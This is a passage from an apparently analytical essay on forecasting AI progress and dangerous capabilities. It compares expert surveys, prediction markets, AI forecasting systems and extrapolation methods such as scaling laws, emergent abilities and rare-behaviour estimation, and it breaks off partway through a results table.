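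When panelists forecast dates, the organiser must fit a probability curve to each person's few answers before combining the forecasts. AI Impacts, for instance, collected three year-probability pairs from each respondent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgment, so a published timeline depends partly on the analyst's choices.

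Larger panels aren't always better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that forecasting programs built on AI models now do about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions, though how well they do on less conventional questions is still unclear. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of these programs with ten professional forecasters. The team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs was 12 points behind.

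### How the 2022 tournament turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

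On AI, both groups expected too little. Three of the questions concerned language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

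| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters, but they also expected more from climate technology, where progress was disappointing. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological progress would explain the experts' forecasts on both AI and climate technology. The four AI questions also all depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than four.

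Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The group median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

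The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how much risk they saw from AI or anything else by 2100. It had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust.

### A better result in 2025

Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its followers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later analysed the answers. Most of the 421 participants were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

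| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

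The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high afterwards.

Among the tests, forecasters missed by the most on Cybench. Based on their written reasons, Epoch AI suspects that some thought the test sounded difficult and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which would attract scrutiny. A forecast of the best *published* score depends partly on what companies choose to publish, so a low forecast may be weak evidence of what the forecaster thinks models can do.

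The survey also included a rare direct test of forecasting capability thresholds, asking whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings under the 2023 version of its framework. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 percent that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30 percent that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time. Three related questions are limited evidence, but the results don't suggest that people who are good at predicting test scores are also good at predicting thresholds.

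Nobody could score the fourth rating, for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. When a company rewrites its framework, forecasts that depend on it can become impossible to score.

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion. The share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose only to about 0.6 percent, when forecasters had expected 2 percent.

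### What happened to forecasts made since

Most of LEAP's longer-range questions are still open, but AI has already overtaken several of its forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three, so the jump was less dramatic than it appears from the percentages.

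The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated almost as quickly. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 percent success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

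That survey was also the first in which LEAP repeated an old question, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had answered nine months earlier, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual answers changed more than the averages did, with 15 percent of people going up by more than one level and 11 percent going down by more than one. Some of that movement is probably noise from people who don't have a settled view.

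Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but that their six-month predictions would have been quite accurate if read as predictions for six to eighteen months.

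Some forecasts were far too low. Todd had forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more than most of the LEAP panel expected, but models reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario written to depict unusually fast progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

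Todd's scoring is informal and covers a handful of questions, several of which measure much the same thing. Of his own five formal forecasts, three were inside his stated range and two were far too slow. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out to be too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

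### Why so many forecasts were too low

One explanation is that forecasters used reference classes from a slower period. For example, LEAP asked in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The more sceptical panelists noted that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). That rate implies about a 9 percent chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027. Todd gave AI 7 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solved the problem on the equations of fluid flow. The rate at which human mathematicians had solved these problems had little bearing on how fast AI would solve them.

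Recent trends can mislead forecasters in the same way. Todd writes that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20 percent.

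Outdated information is a second explanation. Alexander found evidence of it in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which included several milestones that AI had already reached. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027. In late 2024, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked readers to forecast how well AI would do in programming contests. Some people's most optimistic guess for 2027 was below what he thought existing models could already do.

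Still, out-of-date facts account for only part of the error. Epoch AI found that the 2025 survey gave forecasters a revenue figure that was several months old, $4.7 billion, when the right starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far short of $30.4 billion. Similarly, respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected five of its milestones to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT reached all five three months after the survey ended, so the respondents' error did not come from missing old news.

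Alexander suspects that many people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, rather than working out a date, and pick the same number when asked again years later. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, whereas they would have been the same if everyone had kept to their original dates. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

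Overconfidence made the errors worse. Carlini asked for ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. On the programming question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, even though respondents could answer "between 0 and 100 percent". Respondents to the 2025 survey were much better calibrated. Between 70 and 87 percent of their 80 percent ranges contained the result on the five tests, and 58 percent did for revenue. Ranges were optional, though, and the roughly one third of respondents who gave usable ones may have been more careful than the rest. Narrow ranges explain why results surprised people so often, but not why the forecasts kept missing in the same direction.

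Experts' forecasts haven't always erred in the same direction, either. Alexander graded the 2016 AI Impacts survey on its 32 milestones and found six that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Respondents had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. They had also expected AI to beat the best human Angry Birds players by 2020, which it still hadn't done when Alexander wrote. The 2022 survey used much the same method and similar kinds of experts, but its forecasts looked terrible, while the earlier survey's had looked excellent. By Alexander's grading, nine milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90 percent ranges.

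This makes it risky to correct for the recent errors by moving every forecast earlier. Most of the misses since 2022 stem from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent misses would be. It is also not obvious that a developer should listen only to people who expect fast progress. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five tests than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

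## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so they have more to lose from a careless forecast than a survey panelist does. They can trade again whenever news arrives, so prices can change within minutes, while LEAP surveys its experts about once a month.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model passes a certain hacking test by December, and it trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents on each contract. Someone who thinks it is 20 percent can buy a "No" contract for 70 cents, which pays $1 if no model passes. Buying Yes raises the price and buying No lowers it, until nobody wants to trade. If that happens at 34 cents, people read the price as a 34 percent chance.

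A prediction market's price is roughly an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each is willing to risk, because people who bet more move the price further. This weighting makes the price more accurate if the best-informed traders bet the most, and less accurate if the largest bets come from people who take more risk without being better informed.

### Paying for a market when few people trade

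Traders need someone to trade with, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. The economist Robin Hanson designed a way around this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A sponsor funds an automated trader that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. If people hold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, the formula uses

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

A trade costs the value of *C* after it minus the value of *C* before it. The current price of a Yes share is e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)). The sponsor chooses *b*, and with a larger *b* it takes more shares to move the price.

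If *b* = 100 and shares pay $1, the price starts at 0.5. To move it to 0.8, a trader has to buy *y* Yes shares, where e^(*y*/100) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so *y* is about 139. These shares cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or about $92. If the event happens, the trader collects $139 and makes $47. Otherwise, they lose the $92.

These amounts are 100 times the change in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.8, since ln(0.8/0.5) is 0.47 and ln(0.2/0.5) is −0.92. The rule therefore rewards honesty as a proper scoring rule does. A trader who believes the probability is 80 percent expects to make about $19 by moving the price to 0.8, and less by stopping at any other price.

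The sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade. This happens if traders push the price all the way to the right answer, so the sponsor is in effect paying for information.

The fee is small for information about unlikely catastrophes, which a developer might want most. Suppose a market prices a catastrophe at 1 percent and a researcher discovers that the true chance is 2 percent. With *b* = 100, correcting the price earns the researcher an expected 39 cents. To make the discovery worth $1,000, the sponsor would have to set *b* at about 255,000 and risk losing nearly $1.2 million if the event happened.

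### Platforms with and without money

Polymarket and Kalshi run markets in which people bet real money. Manifold runs similar markets with play money and lets its users write the questions. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In 2023, Metaculus also published a second combined forecast, which gave more weight to users with better records and then moved the result away from 50 percent, because pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent.

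Forecasters on Metaculus don't need a trading partner or any capital, so a question can stay open for decades. But someone who is sure the consensus is wrong can't bet heavily against it, and a single forecast barely moves the crowd's median.

### The record on AI

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes prediction markets as the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities available. That may be true for some subjects, but there is little evidence that it is true for AI.

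Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) examined Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026 and identified 6,797 markets that could be useful to someone other than the bettors. Only some dozens tracked AI, with $25 million in total trading, on questions about which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version uses a ranking based on users' votes, which says little about dangerous abilities. The article doesn't report a separate accuracy score for the AI markets. (Its writer used to work for Metaculus and now runs an AI forecasting company, so has a stake in how people rate the alternatives.)

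Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Asterisk found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 elections. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 78 percent of Kalshi's markets but only 67 percent of Polymarket's, although Polymarket had more trading. The platforms differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that heavy trading reduced accuracy.

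Metaculus has a more useful record. In 2023, Metaculus scored its forecasts on all 152 AI questions that had resolved. Lower scores are better:

| | Questions | Community median | Weighted combination | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Numbers and dates (continuous ranked probability score) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score turns a question such as "What will the score be?" into many yes-or-no questions, such as "Will it be below 50?" and "Will it be below 51?", and averages their Brier scores. The baselines are a forecaster who always says 50 percent and one who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range.

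Both baselines are easy to beat. About 70 percent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve No. If the AI questions followed the same pattern, someone who knew nothing about AI could have answered 30 percent every time and scored 0.21, almost as well as the community. The weighted combination would still have been clearly better. Metaculus points out that even a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the community's calibration, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were informative.

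The analysis also provides little evidence about long-range forecasts, because Metaculus averaged each forecast's score over the whole time the question was open. This mixes early forecasts with ones made shortly before the answer was known. Many of the questions were about funding, laws or company strategy rather than what models can do.

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an older review of 259 questions, found weak evidence that the community had overestimated AI progress. Since 2022, panels have mostly underestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says markets and platforms react to news faster than annual surveys, but warns that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

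### Why a price can stay wrong

Traders correct a wrong price only if they can profit by doing so, and in a market with few traders the error may persist. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of only $8,000 each. Asterisk reports that a week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of these markets gave a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they did.

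Long-term questions have a different problem, because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. At 5 percent interest, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today. Suppose that an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within ten years, and that the market pays out only at the end. A Yes contract is then worth 6 cents today and a No contract 55 cents. A well-informed trader will buy Yes only if it costs less than 6 cents, and will buy No only if Yes costs more than 45 cents. Between those prices, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank. For a one-year market on an event with the same 10 percent chance, that range is only about 9.5 to 14 cents.

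Traders can sell early, but then they are betting on what other traders will think in a year or two. An exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on deposits. A subsidy also helps by giving informed traders a larger profit to wait for.

Neither remedy works for a catastrophe after which nobody can collect. A contract on human extinction is worthless to the buyer whether the chance is 1 percent or 50 percent, so its price should be close to zero either way. Milder disasters distort prices too. If *p* is the chance of the event and *v* is the value of a dollar to traders if it happens, relative to its value if it doesn't, a contract that pays $1 should trade at about *pv*/(*pv* + 1 − *p*). With a true chance of 10 percent, the price is 5 cents if the disaster halves the value of money to traders. It is 18 cents if traders expect money to be worth twice as much to them and buy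 the contract as insurance. The usual solution is to ask about an earlier event that everyone would survive, such as a model reaching a capability threshold, and to estimate the remaining steps separately.

Another difficulty is that AI companies' employees may already know the answer to such a question. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Authorities also allege that a Google engineer made more than $1 million on Polymarket using inside data on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026).

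Insider trading can make a price more accurate, since an employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results knows more than any outsider. But outsiders who expect to lose to insiders will stop trading, and the developer loses control of confidential information. Some employees could also change the outcome they are betting on, for instance by delaying a release. A developer could instead run a market for its own staff. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have experimented with internal markets, but Asterisk notes that the trials were small, and a market among a few dozen safety researchers would be even smaller.

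Forecasters can also disagree about how a question should resolve. Platforms try to prevent this with detailed resolution criteria, but Metaculus still annulled 30 of 327 questions in a spring 2026 tournament, even though those questions were about fairly ordinary events. A market on a dangerous capability could pay out when a developer announces that its model has reached the threshold. That is easy to check, but traders would then be forecasting the company's decisions as well as the model's capability.

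### When a price triggers a safety measure

Suppose a developer promises to pause work on a model if the price of a contract on a major cyberattack rises above 20 cents. The chance of an attack is 40 percent if work continues and 5 percent if it pauses.

A price of 40 cents can't last, because it would trigger the pause and make the contract worth 5 cents. A price of 5 cents can't last either, because the developer would continue and the contract would be worth 40. The price can settle only at about 20 cents, with traders thinking a pause about 57 percent likely. If the danger without a pause were 90 percent rather than 40 percent, the price would still settle at about 20 cents, but traders would think a pause 82 percent likely. The developer would see the same price in both cases, although the second danger is more than twice as great.

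Traders who see a real danger and buy contracts that pay out on an attack also lose money if the developer responds by pausing and prevents the attack. People who expect this will be slower to buy.

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to bet on something that the safety measure can't change. If the price of "a model will pass this hacking test by December" leads a developer to hire more security staff, the hiring won't affect whether a model passes. This works when forecasts are used to prepare protections, but not when the measure is to stop training models.

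If a market price triggers something expensive, people also have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose the correct price is 20 cents, the market is at that price, and someone who wants the model released wants to push it down to 10. In a market using Hanson's rule with *b* = 100, doing so has an expected cost of $4.44. Even with *b* at a million, where the sponsor of a market that starts at 50 percent could lose $693,000, the expected cost is only about $44,000. An AI company could easily gain more than that by releasing a model a day earlier.

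The standard reply is that other traders can profit from manipulation by buying the underpriced contracts, which forces the manipulator to spend more to push the price back down. This defence depends on traders who have spare money and know that the price is wrong, and a market on an unreleased model may have few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies thinly traded long-range markets as easy targets for wealthy manipulators. A developer could make manipulation less useful by basing the trigger on the average price over several weeks, or by treating a high price as one piece of evidence among several.

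### Conditional markets

Hanson proposed in 2000 that governments use markets to evaluate policies. A developer could use the same idea to ask traders directly whether a pause would help, with one contract on an attack if it pauses and another on an attack if it doesn't. The exchange refunds everyone who traded the contract whose condition isn't met.

Conditional market prices can mislead because a decision to pause may itself reveal information about the risk. Suppose a developer's private tests have a one in five chance of giving alarming results. If they do, the developer pauses, which reduces the chance of an attack from 20 percent to 10. If the results are reassuring, it carries on, and the chance is 1 percent whether it pauses or not. Traders who know this policy but haven't seen the results will pay 10 cents for "attack if they pause" and 1 cent for "attack if they don't". Anyone who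 reads these prices as the effects of the decision will conclude that pausing makes an attack ten times as likely, when it actually halves the risk in the only situation where the developer pauses.

Randomising the decision fixes this. The developer could announce that it will decide by coin toss in 5 percent of cases, and that the exchange will refund all trades in the other 95 percent. A pause decided by coin toss would not depend on the test results, so traders could infer nothing about the results from it. The prices would be 2.8 cents with a pause and 4.8 cents without one, correctly showing that pausing lowers the average risk.

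However, a developer bound by the coin toss would sometimes have to carry on after alarming results, and no responsible developer could promise to do that. Refunding 95 percent of trades also cuts the expected reward for research to a twentieth, so a sponsor would have to offer about twenty times the subsidy to compensate. Randomisation is better suited to choices between two acceptable options, such as which of two monitoring systems to install first. Alternatively, a developer could publish its test results before trading begins, so that its decision reveals nothing new. That would work only if it published everything that influenced the decision, including results that could help an attacker.

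Metaculus has tried conditional forecasts, but Asterisk reports that potential users haven't taken them up so far and that they are technically difficult for forecasters.

### AI forecasting systems

AI systems could remove some of these obstacles. They can forecast thousands of obscure questions without tying up capital, and a developer could give them confidential test results without inviting outsiders to trade on that information. This would be useful only if the systems forecast well.

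The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI models on ForecastBench, which asks for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI explains that this means a model can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates others from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, built by Cassi AI, the *p*-value was 0.41, so a gap this large would often appear by chance between equally accurate forecasters. This is weaker evidence of parity than a test showing that the gap is small.

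Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The superforecasters and the newest systems answered different questions, so their results must be adjusted for how hard each set was. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

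ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for questions taken from markets, so a good score on these questions may owe a lot to the human traders who set the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August did worse than they would have done by copying the price. None did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't beat the price either, so this failing isn't particular to AI.

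Metaculus avoids some of these problems in FutureEval, where programs and professional forecasters answer the same new questions and the programs can't see the professionals' answers. When a yes-or-no question resolves Yes, the score is 100 ln(*a*/*h*), where *a* is the AI team's probability and *h* is the human team's. If it resolves No, Metaculus compares the probabilities the teams gave to No. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

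In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03, meaning it typically gave the correct answer about 18 percent less probability than the humans did. In spring 2026, Metaculus measured a score of −1.25 over 99 shared questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson reported an even smaller gap in summer. Nine of the ten individual professionals outscored every program in spring, but only four did in summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament also open to humans.

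The questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved within about five months and covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries and petrol prices. Forecasters can look up past values for both.

Forecasting habits that work on such questions may fail on questions about new AI capabilities. Metaculus told its own forecasting programs that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This was sensible advice for that spring's yes-or-no questions, two thirds of which resolved No. But the same habit may have contributed to human panels' low forecasts of AI progress, and a program that learns from those forecasters' reasoning could learn the habit too.

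Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the kinds of questions on which nobody yet knows how well AI systems do. Testing their forecasts about a dangerous ability that no model has shown would be even harder, because there may be no market price for the systems to start from, and researchers have few resolved questions of the same kind to check their answers against.

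## Extrapolating measured capability

To extrapolate, a forecaster measures existing models, fits a curve to the results and extends it, without needing a crowd or a market price. Evaluators already rely on this method. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended capability trends to put an upper bound on the risk from further development over the next six months, provided that nothing broke the trend.

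A bound like this depends on three relationships, each with weaker evidence than the one before. More computing power in training makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to raise test scores, and forecasters take higher scores to mean that the model can do more in the world.

### From computing power to test scores

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score also used to judge forecasters.

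Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *B* at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer can work out what loss to expect from a given amount of computation.

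By this formula, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text has a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14 to 16 percent.

Such formulas, called scaling laws, are the most dependable part of the chain. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The constants in the formulas are less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the data from Hoffmann's team and calculated that error bars as narrow as the team's would have required over 600,000 training runs. The team had probably done fewer than 500.

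Unfortunately, a rise from 14 to 16 percent doesn't tell anyone whether the model can now write a working computer virus. For that, forecasters look at test scores, and they usually fit an S-shaped curve:

*y* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*ax* + *b*)))

The score *y* runs from 0 to 1, and *x* can be the logarithm of training compute, the release date, or some general measure of ability. The forecaster estimates *a* and *b* from past models. An increase in *x* that raises one model's score from 2 to 4 percent would raise another's from 50 to 67 percent, and a third's from 96 to 98 percent. The curve is a convenient assumption. It keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 percent and has often fitted well, but a new test may not follow it.

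Scores also depend on the effort people put into using the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a simple set of tools, scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems. The best public entry known to use the same model scored 62 percent.

Inferring real-world ability from a test score relies mostly on assumption. A limitations note from METR (2026) reports that in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test, which consists of priced programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and its author still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

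### Abilities that appear suddenly

An S-curve is hard to fit if every model so far has scored zero. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects cases where this had happened. Versions of GPT-3 with up to about 7 billion weights could do almost no three-digit addition or two-digit multiplication, and the version with 13 billion did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

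Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with independent probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50 to 70 to 90 to 99 percent, the score rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 to 90 percent. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct multiple-choice answer first. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly instead of jumping.

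I think this reply is right about many of the jumps, but it offers developers little reassurance, because a capability threshold may depend on whether a model gets every step right.

The scoring rule doesn't explain every case, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that scores on several exam-style tests stayed near chance until a model's loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. On two of the tests, the turn remained under a smooth scoring rule. Schaeffer et al. (2024) described a further complication with multiple-choice tests. A model's choice also depends on the probability it gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, which doesn't change in step with the probability of the right one.

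Later researchers have had some success at predicting jumps. On a test with 100 questions, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts looks the same as one that never succeeds. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore let small models try each problem up to 100,000 times. The tiny success rates followed a regular trend, which the researchers used to predict the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion weights, with an error of 0.05 percent.

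Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on the task itself. This makes the jump appear in smaller models, and more training data shifts it to even smaller ones. By extrapolating this trend to zero extra data, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability without extra training. That gives up to 18 months' notice if the computing power of the largest training runs doubles every nine months, an estimate Pimpale and colleagues quote from earlier research. The team used only four standard language tests and fairly small open models.

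### Rare behaviours in a large deployment

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries and then serve billions, so a behavior that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in testing but will occur thousands of times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) gives a method for estimating such risks from a small test.

They first measure, for each test query, the probability *p* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, which works even when *p* is one in a billion. Otherwise they sample many responses to the same query. They then convert each probability to a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*), and look only at the highest scores.

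The forecast relies on statistical theory about the largest values in big random samples. If the scores have a common type of tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *s* falls in a straight line as *s* rises. The forecaster fits that line to the highest-scoring queries in the test and extends it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds a constant to the highest expected score, which is equivalent to dividing the corresponding −ln *p* by a constant.

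Here is an invented example in which that constant is 2:

| Queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 1 in 3.5 |

Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour. But extrapolating the trend in those queries' probabilities of producing it would still give the forecast that a million queries will probably include one that produces it about 29 percent of the time.

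Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage will be representative for many risks, and suggest updating the forecast during deployment as new queries come in. I expect this to work better for accidents than for attacks, since a person trying to get help with a weapon will keep changing the query until something works.

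### Forecasts checked on later models

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether extrapolation can predict the scores of models the forecaster hasn't seen. They divided 38 language models with scores on six tests into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on.

Some of their methods predicted scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, and then the score from that. One such measure was Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and the other was PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on several tests. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of their time, where 0.1 means ten percentage points:

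| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
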